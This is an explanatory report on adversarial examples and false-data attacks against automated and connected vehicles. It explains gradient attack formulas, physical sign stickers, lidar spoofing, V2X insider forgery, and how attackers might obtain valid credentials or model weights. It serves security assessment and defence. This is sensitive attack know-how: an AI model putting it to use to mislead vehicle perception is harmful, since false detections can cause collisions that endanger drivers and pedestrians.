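# Adversarial examples as a security risk in cyber-physical driving systems and the Internet of Vehicles

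## What adversarial examples are and how connected vehicles use data

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice, called a perturbation, could alter the label a model gave to a photograph. Driving software uses related models to find other road users and read signs, so a wrong output can, for example, make a car brake hard on an empty road or fail to brake behind a stopped lorry. Many newer cars also receive data by radio from other vehicles and roadside equipment, so an attacker can reach the models through these radio links as well as through what the camera sees.

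Engineers class a car as a cyber-physical system, meaning that its computers sense and control physical things. An attack on a car can therefore cause a collision, which cannot be undone the way an office network's files can be restored. The Internet of Vehicles is the network that links such cars to each other, to roadside equipment and to remote servers.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

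Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind a van that begins to slow. In the sensing stage, the car's camera turns light from the van into a grid of numbers, and radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) add their own readings. Next, in the detection stage, a neural network turns this data into a list of objects, each with a class, a box around it and a confidence score. For example, it might list a van 30 metres ahead with a score of 0.9. The software discards objects whose score falls below a threshold.

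A detection covers a single instant. Tracking links the van's box in this frame to its boxes in earlier frames and estimates the van's speed from how the boxes change. Prediction extends the track a few seconds forward, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and control turns the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. The car slows, which changes what the camera captures next, and the process repeats.

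Errors can shrink or grow as they pass along this chain. At 20 metres per second, a car with a camera running at 20 frames a second covers one metre between frames. Trackers usually keep an object for several frames after its last detection, so missing a van in one frame seldom matters. If the van goes undetected for a full second, the car travels 20 metres with no object to brake for, even though the van is slowing and the gap is shrinking. If the van's box instead drifts sideways by a tenth of a metre in each frame, the tracker computes a sideways speed of 2 metres per second, and the system may predict a lane change that is not happening.

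Some newer systems replace several of these stages with one large network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The network still performs the same functions, but engineers have fewer intermediate outputs to inspect.

### Data from other vehicles and the roadside

A connected car can also receive data from the same van, which broadcasts its position, speed and heading in a basic safety message, typically ten times a second. This is one use of V2X, "vehicle to everything", the radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, infrastructure or networks. The US government's *National V2X Deployment Plan* (2024) describes messages that carry the location and actions of vehicles and other road users. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a US Department of Transportation briefing, lists the components that support these messages: on-board units in vehicles, roadside units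 at junctions, the internal network that connects a car's computers, traffic-management centres, and a credential system that issues digital certificates. The certificates let a receiver check that a message came from an enrolled device, but not that its content is true.

A basic safety message gives the sending vehicle's position and speed as numbers, so the receiving car can pass them straight to tracking without using its detection network. This is useful when a truck hides the sending vehicle from all of the car's sensors. But the car then has no sensor data of its own to compare with the message, so the messages that add the most information are also the hardest to check.

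Basic safety messages describe only their senders, so vehicles receive no information about a pedestrian or an old car without a radio unless another source reports it. Collaborative perception addresses this by combining sensor data from several vehicles to detect objects that one vehicle alone might miss. Designers can combine the data at three points.

| Method | What the sender transmits | Where it joins the receiver's processing | What the receiver can re-examine |
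|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw sensor data, such as lidar points | Before detection | The measurements themselves |
| Intermediate fusion | Feature maps, the grids of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output | Inside the detection network | Very little, since the numbers have no direct physical reading |
| Late fusion | Finished detections, with boxes and confidence scores | After detection, usually at tracking | Whether the object is plausible, but not the evidence for it |

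Early fusion needs the most radio capacity and late fusion the least. Intermediate fusion falls between them, and much of the research favours it. However, it requires the sender and receiver to run compatible neural networks, which is hard to achieve across rival manufacturers.

### How far V2X had spread by late 2026

In the United States, V2X is still largely limited to pilot projects. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator, permits only cellular V2X (C-V2X), which derives from mobile-phone standards, in new installations. Roadside units that use the older technology, DSRC, must stop operating on 14 December 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). The deadline will affect few units, since the same notice describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse"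 and reports 124 active licensees nationwide.

The main federal effort is a $60 million programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site must pass a readiness demonstration before it receives money for the next phase, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* from September 2026. Texas held its demonstration in July and Utah in August, both with carmakers' own vehicles and cars with aftermarket units. Arizona had not yet held its demonstration. USDOT slides from spring 2025 list 750 roadside units (100 of them virtual) and 400 on-board units planned for the Arizona site, with all the on-board units intended for fleet vehicles. Laura Chace, who heads the industry body ITS America, told a Senate subcommittee in June that transport technology deployments are "often fragmented into pilots and demonstration projects". In her testimony, *The Need for Speed* (Chace,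 2026), she blames procurement problems and a lack of interoperability and long-term funding.

Europe has far more equipped cars. Traffic Technology Today reported that a Toyota engineer put the number at 2.5 million, with around 3,000 roadside units. Volkswagen alone has built about 2.3 million, according to eeNews Europe, so much of the European fleet appears to come from one manufacturer. CINEA, the EU agency that funds much of the roadside equipment, counts over 2,000 stations in operation, and the industry body ERTICO estimates that coverage extends to about 32,700 km of the EU's main transport network.

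European law has lagged behind the equipment. In 2019, the Commission adopted common rules for these systems, which the EU calls cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS). Parliament and the Council objected, and the rules never entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A replacement is at the stage of a workshop and a planned study. The first harmonised communication profile, published in September 2025, covers a short-range radio closely related to the DSRC that the United States is retiring.

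China is building roadside and vehicle equipment together. The most recent figures come from a newspaper article, *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* ("Will future vehicles have to carry C-V2X?") (范, 2026), and not directly from an official body. A market-research institute counted 344,000 new passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the market. This figure covers half a year's sales, whereas the European totals cover many years of production. China also had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026 and 20 pilot cities. In July the transport ministry published a draft national standard that would require new commercial coaches and trucks to leave the factory with V2X terminals, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect.

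These numbers are mostly for warning systems. CINEA lists road-works alerts, speed limits, weather alerts and slow-vehicle warnings among the services on European roads. In the Texas and Utah demonstrations, the equipment warned drivers of red-light violations and pedestrians. A roadside sensor that detects a pedestrian and sends the result to a car is already a simple case of late sharing, but the warning goes to a human driver, who can look at the crossing and see if it is empty.

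Collaborative perception that feeds an automated driving system is further off. In the same September 2026 update, USDOT invited proposals for prototypes of cooperative driving automation, with up to $5 million in total for the winners. 范 reports that Li Keqiang, chief scientist of China's national centre for connected vehicles, expected carmakers there to put vehicle-road-cloud functions into cars' infotainment systems during 2026 and to connect them with driving systems in 2027. According to eeNews Europe, the safety case for Volkswagen's system cites simulations in which cars begin partial braking in response to a radio message. In most of today's equipped cars, a false message would cause a false warning, which the driver could check by looking at the road, but that check is lost once the brakes respond to the message directly.

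### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey from Tongji University in Shanghai, define the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. Write x for the original input, y for the correct answer and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

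maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, here caps the change to any single input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Other versions cap the overall size of the change or the number of inputs changed. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the optimisation drives the output towards a particular wrong label, for example so that a stop sign is classified as a speed limit sign.

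The perturbation budget is a rough way to keep changes too small for people to notice, and it suits digital images better than roads. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. A false position in a V2X message has to seem plausible to software, which may accept errors that a person would find absurd or reject errors that a person would miss. The attacker solves the same maximisation problem in each case, but with a different set of allowed changes.

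The fast gradient sign method solves a simplified version of the problem in one step. Near the original input, a straight-line approximation describes the loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input i, or how fast the loss rises when that input alone increases. The first term on the right is fixed. Each of the others contains only one δᵢ, and the budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. Each of these terms is largest when the attacker moves the input by the full ε, upward if its slope is positive and downward if it is negative. This gives δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ), and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, using the same calculation that training performs at every step.

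A linear model shows why tiny changes can add up to a large error. Let a detector compute a score as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs and report a vehicle whenever the score is above zero. The mean absolute weight is 0.02, and the score for a certain image is 0.6. The attacker changes every input by 0.05, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change moves the score by only 0.001 on average, but there are 1,000 of them and they all push the same way:

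1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the vehicle disappears from the output. A budget of 0.03 would have been enough to bring the score to zero. A camera image has millions of inputs, so each change can be even smaller, provided the weights do not shrink in proportion.

For a linear model the straight-line approximation is exact. In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, and one long step may land somewhere less damaging than the approximation promised. Projected gradient descent deals with this by repeating the method in small steps. After each step the attacker computes the slopes afresh at the new input, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or outside the valid range of the sensor:

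xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

In this formula, α is the step size, ∇L is the list of slopes, and Π is the projection, or pulling back. Yan and Yin regard the repeated method as practitioners' default gradient attack. If the one-step method fools a detector, the detector is weak, but a failed attempt shows little because the repeated method may still succeed. Even the repeated method searches for the worst case without any guarantee of finding it.

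### What the attacker needs to know

Both methods need the slopes, so the attacker must know the model's internals. An attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks it but can, for example, submit many inputs and observe the outputs. Yan and Yin distinguish score-based attacks, where the model returns confidence values, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final category. Confidence values are far more informative because they show whether a change to the input helped the attack even before the category changes.

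Query-based attacks are easier to run against an online service than against a moving car, because an attacker at the roadside cannot show a passing vehicle a thousand variants of a sign and read the detector's confidence for each one. An attacker with the same model of car in a garage can do this more easily, but still has to extract the detector's outputs.

The other method requires no access to the target. The attacker builds a white-box adversarial example on a source model and tries it on the target. Researchers say that the example transfers if it fools both. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data for the same task come to depend on similar features of the input, so a change that exploits one model tends to exploit another. Transfer is not guaranteed, however, and a high success rate on the source model does not show how well the attack will work against a different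 design. For production cars, only tests on commercial vehicles can show that. The risk is greater within a single fleet, where thousands of cars may run an identical detector. If an input fools that detector in a laboratory, only differences in distance, light and camera angle can prevent it from fooling the other cars.

### Poisoning, hacking and sensor error

Data poisoning also makes a model err, but the attacker acts earlier, adding altered samples to the training set to change what the model learns. An adversarial example is an input given to the trained model during use, which Yan and Yin call inference, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Careful control of training data therefore defends against poisoning but does almost nothing against adversarial examples, because a model trained on clean data is also vulnerable to them.

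Ordinary hacking need not involve a model error. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 126 reported cyber incidents against autonomous vehicles. In one of its examples, a flaw in the Nissan Leaf's phone app gave hackers access to the car's heater and battery systems. In cases like this, the software carried out a command correctly, but for the wrong person. In an industry report the paper draws on, the most common points of entry were servers, keyless entry systems and mobile apps, and at least 80% of the attacks were remote. Such incident counts show that people attack connected cars, but they don't measure how often attackers use adversarial examples.

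The distinction between adversarial examples and other attacks also applies to V2X messages. If a fixed rule warns the driver whenever a vehicle ahead reports hard braking, a forged report triggers the rule as its designers intended, so the report is false data but not an adversarial example. If a learned model screens incoming messages and the attacker crafts the forged report to evade it, the report is also an adversarial example. Attackers can also deliver adversarial examples by hacking, for instance by taking over a roadside unit and using it to send feature maps designed to mislead the cars that receive them.

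Accidental sensor errors can be large, but nobody chooses them to fool the detector. Low sun washes out a camera image, and tall buildings degrade satellite positions, a problem that USDOT flags because safety-critical V2X applications need accuracy better than 1.5 metres. Suppose every weight in the linear detector above has the same absolute size, 0.02, and each input changes by 0.05 as before, but up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 instead of 1.0. A random drop of 0.6 would be nineteen standard deviations from the mean, so in practice it would never happen. A detector can therefore be very robust to noise but very weak against an attacker, and millions of uneventful kilometres on the road measure only its robustness to noise.

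### Malicious data in the Internet of Vehicles

Yan and Yin write that "adversarial examples can serve as malicious data in the Internet of Vehicles". They give the example of a maliciously modified traffic sign that misleads an automated vehicle's decision-making system.

Experiments on adversarial examples usually test one classifier on one image and stop at the wrong label. Treating the input as malicious data also means asking where it came from, which component used it next and who else received it. Suppose an altered road sign fools the first car that passes, and that car shares its finished detections with others. The cars behind it then hold a false sign in their own maps of the road, even though their cameras never captured the sign and their detectors made no mistake. Checking the sender's identity would not reveal the problem, because the first car is an honest participant with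 valid credentials. Testing each classifier alone would also miss how the error spreads between cars.

However, the sentence is a way of framing the problem, not a research finding. The survey covers environment perception, and its example uses camera input. The tasks that Yan and Yin list as vulnerable, including sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar perception and trajectory prediction, can all run inside a single car. Extending the claim to the network requires separate evidence that an attacker can perturb shared data within the limits imposed by message formats and plausibility checks, and that the resulting error persists through tracking and planning long enough to change the vehicle's motion.

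## Defining the attacker and the points where false data can enter

Whether false data can change a car's motion depends on who supplies it, what they know and which parts of the system they can reach. A threat model specifies these conditions, along with the attacker's goal and limits. Without one, an assessor can learn little from a report that an attack fooled a detector in 90% of frames, because the attacker may have needed the detector's internal weights and a week of computing. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that some papers do not state their assumed threat model, which readers need to estimate how likely an attack is.

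In the threat model of *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker wants to make a car stop or leave its lane. The attacker has the weights of the neural network that processes camera images, but has no access to the other sensor inputs, the control software or the driving rules. The car drives without human involvement, so the attacker does not need to hide the altered image from people. If a safety driver were in the car, the attacker would need to hide it, which would make the attack harder.

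### The entry points

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides an attacker's access into three kinds. An attacker with physical access can change objects around the vehicle or interfere with its exposed sensors. One with remote access can change communicated data or signals, and one with privileged access can change stored data, software or the model. The table applies these three kinds of access to the six places where false data can enter a connected car.

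| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scene before the sensors | A place the car will pass, or another vehicle near it | Comparison between sensors, with maps and over time |
| Sensor signal | A transmitter or light source that can reach the sensor | Checks for physically impossible readings; comparison between sensors and over time |
| V2X messages | A radio and valid credentials | Digital signatures, misbehaviour detection and revocation |
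| Shared perception data | Control of a participating vehicle or roadside unit | Digital signatures; comparison of data from several participants |
| In-vehicle network | Control of one computer on the network | Separation of critical systems; message authentication and anomaly detection, where the maker has installed them |
| Links to remote servers | A weakness in an app, website, account or server | Login controls, encryption and authentication between car and server |

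Attacks through the scene or the sensor signal need no credentials, because light from a road sign carries no signature. The car can only check whether its readings are plausible. The attacker can also be moving, as in *Beyond Crash* (2026), where the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. Attacks on the sensor signal need special equipment. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists laser emitters as the requirement for lidar spoofing, in which false light pulses make the lidar register objects that do not exist. Existing defences look for points that should be hidden behind a solid object, or for objects that only one sensor detects. These checks work less well on shared data, because an attacker who computes a false lidar scan can make it obey the same physical rules.

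Dozens of small computers inside a car exchange messages, in many vehicles over a controller area network (CAN). Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven new flaws in CAN XL, the latest version of this network. Researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial hardware. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could replace messages, shut down other computers or send different data to different systems. The flaws do not give an attacker a way into the car, and few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe industry practice against false CAN messages as relatively mature. The Georgia Tech results suggest that this maturity has not carried over to CAN XL, whose core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known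 weakness of the older versions.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into the system and can alter data between the sensors, the perception model and the control software. Such an attacker may not need an adversarial example, because sending a false brake command is simpler than crafting an input that makes a neural network trigger one. Adversarial examples matter more if the car's design isolates the perception computer from the brakes, or if the attacker wants a crash to look like a perception error.

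Remote servers are a common weak point. More than a third of the vulnerabilities in connected-car software come from external apps, websites and cloud services, according to *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). *Impact of Intelligent Technologies on IoV Security* (Bilal, Sharif et al., 2026) describes the cloud as the central hub that directs roadside units and vehicles. A single break-in there could therefore affect more cars than an altered sign, which affects only the cars that pass it.

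### How V2X credentials work

Anyone with a cheap microcontroller board can send and receive European V2X messages, because they travel as simple Wi-Fi packets (Misell, 2026, *All Cars Are Broadcasting*). Receivers therefore rely on digital signatures to reject messages from outsiders.

A V2X device keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to others. To sign a message, it combines the private key with the message to compute a short number, the signature. The receiver checks the signature using the message and the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing a single digit of a reported speed makes it fail.

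The receiver also needs a reason to trust the public key. A certificate provides one: it is a statement, signed by an authority, that the key belongs to an enrolled device with certain permissions for a certain period. Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System*, describe how a device obtains its certificates under the American standards, which the European ones increasingly resemble:

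1. The manufacturer installs a key pair in the device and registers the public key with an enrolment authority.
2. When the device enters use, it signs a request with the private key and receives an enrolment certificate, which identifies it to the credential system.
3. It uses the enrolment certificate to request pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity, and signs its road messages with the keys that match them.

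In the United States, a device model must also pass security testing before its maker can enrol it, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024).

Before broadcasting a basic safety message, the car adds the time, signs the message and attaches its certificate or a short reference to it. The receiver checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to an authority on a published trust list. It also checks that the certificate is still valid and that its holder is not on the revocation list. If an attacker records a message and replays it later, the receiver can detect the old timestamp, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains. These checks have to be fast because 100 equipped vehicles in range, each sending ten messages a second, give a car 1,000 signatures to check every second.

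#### Changing certificates to protect privacy

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it across a city. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes giving each car at least 20 pseudonym certificates a week, all valid at the same time, and changing between them frequently, for example every five minutes. Twenty certificates cover 100 minutes of driving before the car has to reuse one. Reuse lets an observer link journeys within that week, but not across weeks. An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, which came to 105,120 per car, and storing up to three years' supply would have cost too much. With the cheaper design, however, an attacker who takes over one car gets 20 valid identities and can pose as several vehicles.

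The system also prevents the organisations that issue certificates from tracking cars. A registration authority knows which device is asking, while a separate pseudonym authority creates the certificates. The device generates a secret number a and sends the registration authority the public key A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing A from a is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a from A on an ordinary computer. For certificate number i, the registration authority adds a value f(i), which the device can also calculate, and the pseudonym authority adds a random number cᵢ:

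public key in certificate i = A + f(i)G + cᵢG

matching private key = a + f(i) + cᵢ

The pseudonym authority encrypts the certificate and cᵢ so that only the device can read them. The registration authority therefore cannot recognise the certificate when the car uses it, and the pseudonym authority does not know which car it belongs to. Neither authority knows *a*, so neither can sign messages as the car. One request can produce thousands of certificates. However, this separation complicates revocation, because several organisations must cooperate to identify all of a misbehaving car's certificates.

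### Why a signed message can still be false

Signing is the last step before transmission. The car's software calculates a position, writes it into a message and passes the message to the signing hardware, which cannot check the position. Suppose an insider's car is travelling at 20 metres per second but reports that it has stopped 30 metres ahead of another car. If the insider changes the numbers before signing, the signature is still valid, the certificate genuine and the timestamp correct. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) notes that V2X messages describe a vehicle's claimed state, not its verified physical state.

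Shared perception data has the same weakness. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that an insider can alter a lidar scan or feature map before the software puts it in a cryptographically protected message. Stronger cryptography would not prevent this. Secure hardware that runs the perception software as well as the signing could prevent some tampering, but they consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as power use.

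Misbehaviour detection is meant to close this gap. Ansari, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *VASP*, call it the second line of defence, after authentication. A receiving car can flag a sender whose position jumps erratically and report it to the credential system. USDOT says that the system adds a device to the revocation list once the device crosses a misbehaviour threshold, after which other devices ignore its messages. Until then, a receiver has only its own checks. *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) finds that the specifications for direct 5G radio between vehicles lack detailed procedures for revoking insiders or detecting their unusual behaviour, so other parts of the system must provide them.

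The designers of the original American system accepted this gap because they assumed that messages would only produce warnings. According to Brecht and colleagues, an unpublished risk assessment concluded that attacks on the credential system posed no direct risk to life. The main concern was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. That conclusion does not hold for a car that brakes in response to a message, as in the Volkswagen simulations, so engineers who add this function need a new assessment.

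### The threat-model template

A useful template has six fields: goal, knowledge, access, time budget, need for stealth and limits.

A threat model should state both how the attacker wants to falsify the data and what the attacker wants to happen on the road. The attacker may want to hide an object, invent one or shift one to a false position, in order to make a car brake hard, cause a collision or disrupt traffic. Both matter because an attack can falsify the data and still be harmless, for example if it hides a parked car three lanes away. Ansari and colleagues distinguish malicious attackers, who want to do harm even at a loss to themselves, from rational ones, who seek personal profit and are therefore more predictable.

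*Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's knowledge of the model from their knowledge of the whole system. An attacker may know every weight in the detector but nothing about the planning software. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks* finds that this is the most common assumption in research. Such an attacker can calculate how to make the detector fail, but cannot be sure that the car will react.

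The table applies the template to two attackers. The description of the insider closely follows the threat model in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026).

| Field | Roadside attacker | Insider vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make passing cars miss or misidentify an object, or brake for one that is not there | Hide, invent or shift an object in another car's combined perception, causing hard braking or a collision |
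| Knowledge | Public information about car models; no access to the target's perception model | A copy of the perception model; no knowledge of the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software |
| Access | The scene and, with suitable equipment, exposed sensors | Full control of its own sensors, software and radio, with valid credentials |
| Time budget | Long preparation, then a few seconds as each car passes | One sensing cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds, with under 50 milliseconds for computing the false data |
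| Need for stealth | Must avoid attention from people at the site and pass the car's own sensor checks | Must pass checks on format, physical plausibility and agreement with other vehicles |
| Limits | Cannot sign V2X messages, alter data inside the car or see the model's outputs | Cannot break the cryptography, alter other vehicles' messages or control every vehicle nearby |

The roadside attacker has plenty of time to prepare but gets no feedback. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that first detects a sign from 60 metres away has three seconds before reaching it, or 60 frames at 20 frames a second. During that time the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle changes, so an attack that works in a single photograph may fail for most of the approach.

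The insider can watch the traffic and adapt, but it must send its false data before the victim combines the data for that cycle, and it cannot yet see what the other vehicles will send. Zhang, Jin and colleagues show that an insider can use data from one cycle to prepare false data for the next. At 20 metres per second, a car moves one to two metres in a cycle, so the insider must predict where the victim and the target object will be. An experiment therefore overstates the threat if it gives the attacker everyone's data for the current cycle or unlimited time to compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on feature maps for assuming that the attacker had everyone's current data.

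### When white-box knowledge is realistic

It is often reasonable to assume that the insider has a copy of the model, because cars that share feature maps usually carry the same neural network, and an attacker with full control of one car can inspect its copy. If manufacturers use different networks and connect them through adapters, the insider has to build the attack on its own model and rely on it transferring to the others. With late fusion, the insider needs no model, because it can write a false object into the list it shares. For now, both kinds of insider are more relevant to planned systems than to cars on the road.

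An outsider would need another source. If the manufacturer uses an open-source model, anyone can download the weights. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) suggests buying or renting the target car and reverse engineering its perception software. Some evidence suggests this can work. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes a talk on how researchers with physical access to Tesla's Autopilot computer got past its protection by disturbing its supply voltage, which let them extract arbitrary code and user data. The same protection guarded the machine-learning models, so the researchers could probably have reached those too.

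That work took specialist skill. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks* describes attacks that need white-box access as less realistic on real roads, unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. This is fair for a lone attacker with one target, but less so for a fleet of identical cars, because one successful extraction of the model could expose every car until the manufacturer updates it. An assessor can treat a white-box result as a near-worst case and a transfer result as a better guide to what a roadside attacker could do.

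### How an attacker could obtain valid credentials

The simplest way to send false data with a valid signature is to own an equipped car. Brecht and colleagues assume that private keys stay in secure hardware, but the owner does not have to extract them, because anyone who controls the software that sends data to that hardware can have false data signed with the car's genuine keys. A hacker who takes over somebody else's car can do the same, and the certificates would then lead investigators to an innocent owner.

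Stealing the keys would let the attacker sign messages from other equipment. The Tesla researchers also extracted a key, unique to that computer, which authenticates it to the company's servers. This shows that an attacker with physical access can sometimes get keys out of a car's hardware, although the extracted key was not a V2X key. Under Brecht and colleagues' design, a car can hold certificates covering one to three years, so a thief who obtained the matching keys could use them until the certificates expired, unless the authorities noticed and revoked the certificates first.

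Roadside units are attractive targets because many cars trust their messages. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) observes that a roadside unit compromised by an outsider behaves like an insider and can influence every vehicle within range. Certificates can limit the damage because, as *Mode 0* (2026) notes, they can restrict a device to certain permissions, a certain region and a short period. A certificate stolen from a roadside unit in one city could be useless in another, and would expire even if nobody reported the theft.

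An attacker might also target the organisations that issue certificates. Misell's talk offered to explain how outsiders could get their own root authority, which can vouch for other authorities and devices, onto the EU's trust list. Summarising the talk in *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, Laskov (2026) calls the European security architecture acceptable but describes the organisations responsible for establishing trust as its weakest link. Laskov gives no example of an attacker exploiting this weakness, so the summary is a reason to audit these organisations, not evidence of a breach. A malicious authority could issue valid credentials to any number of false vehicles, so the consequences would be much wider than those of a stolen car key.

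## Assessing attacks on a vehicle's own sensors

A roadside attacker can mislead a car's sensors by altering an object in the scene or by sending light into a camera or lidar. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they counted successes.

### Why a physical attack is harder than a digital one

A digital attacker can set every pixel of an image, but a physical attacker alters an object once and cannot control how the camera captures it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes what can make a physical attack fail. Distance and angle change from frame to frame, light and weather vary, and the background, which the attacker cannot alter, also changes. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and a perturbation too faint for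 the camera to register has no effect.

Distance alone removes a lot of detail from a camera image. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide spans about 76 pixels at 10 metres but only about 13 at 60 metres. A fine pattern that fools a detector at 10 metres therefore blurs away at 60, and the network may respond quite differently to a coarse pattern that works at 60 metres once it appears six times larger at 10.

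Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many views at once. They call the method expectation over transformation:

maximise E[log P(y\* | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here x is the original object's appearance, x′ is the altered version, and y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or brightness, or a printing error. P is the probability the model gives the wrong label, d measures the visible difference, and E is the average over all the transformations. At each step, the attacker samples some transformations, computes the gradients through them, and changes x′ in the direction that improves the objective on average.

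Suppose perturbation A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at 10 metres, 0.05 at 20 metres and 0.02 at 30 metres, while perturbation B gives 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65. An attacker with a single photograph taken at 10 metres would choose A. Expectation over transformation instead favours the perturbation with the higher average log probability across all three distances. This is B, with an average of −0.43 against −2.31 for A, because its probability never falls below 0.60, even though its highest value is lower than A's.

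Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and as a turtle in only two. A printed baseball was given the intended wrong label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. The researchers also found that withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An attacker who wants an altered sign to work in all conditions therefore has to make the change easier for people to see.

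### The dispute over altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar objective to road signs. They averaged over real photographs as well as simulated changes, confined the perturbation to the surface of the sign, and penalised colours that printers reproduce badly. In their best-known test, they put black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. A classifier misclassified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 100% of still images, taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of frames sampled from video shot from a moving car.

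Eykholt and colleagues carried out this white-box attack on a classifier they had trained themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped more randomly, the share of images given the intended wrong label fell to 70%. The car drove at up to 20 mph on a straight track while a smartphone recorded video for later analysis, so the car's own software played no part in the test.

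In the same month, July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois reached the opposite conclusion in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They argued that a moving car's camera captures a sign from many positions, so a perturbation that works from only a few of them hardly matters. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, their most effective attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

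The experiment was weaker than the title suggests. At the longer distance, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One perturbation, built against a classifier, worked better from farther away. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues built each perturbation for a single view and left open whether anyone could build one for many views.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then raised a stronger objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of Eykholt's signs, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, but a detector has to find the sign first. The box it draws is rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted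 and rescaled in ways the attacker did not plan for.

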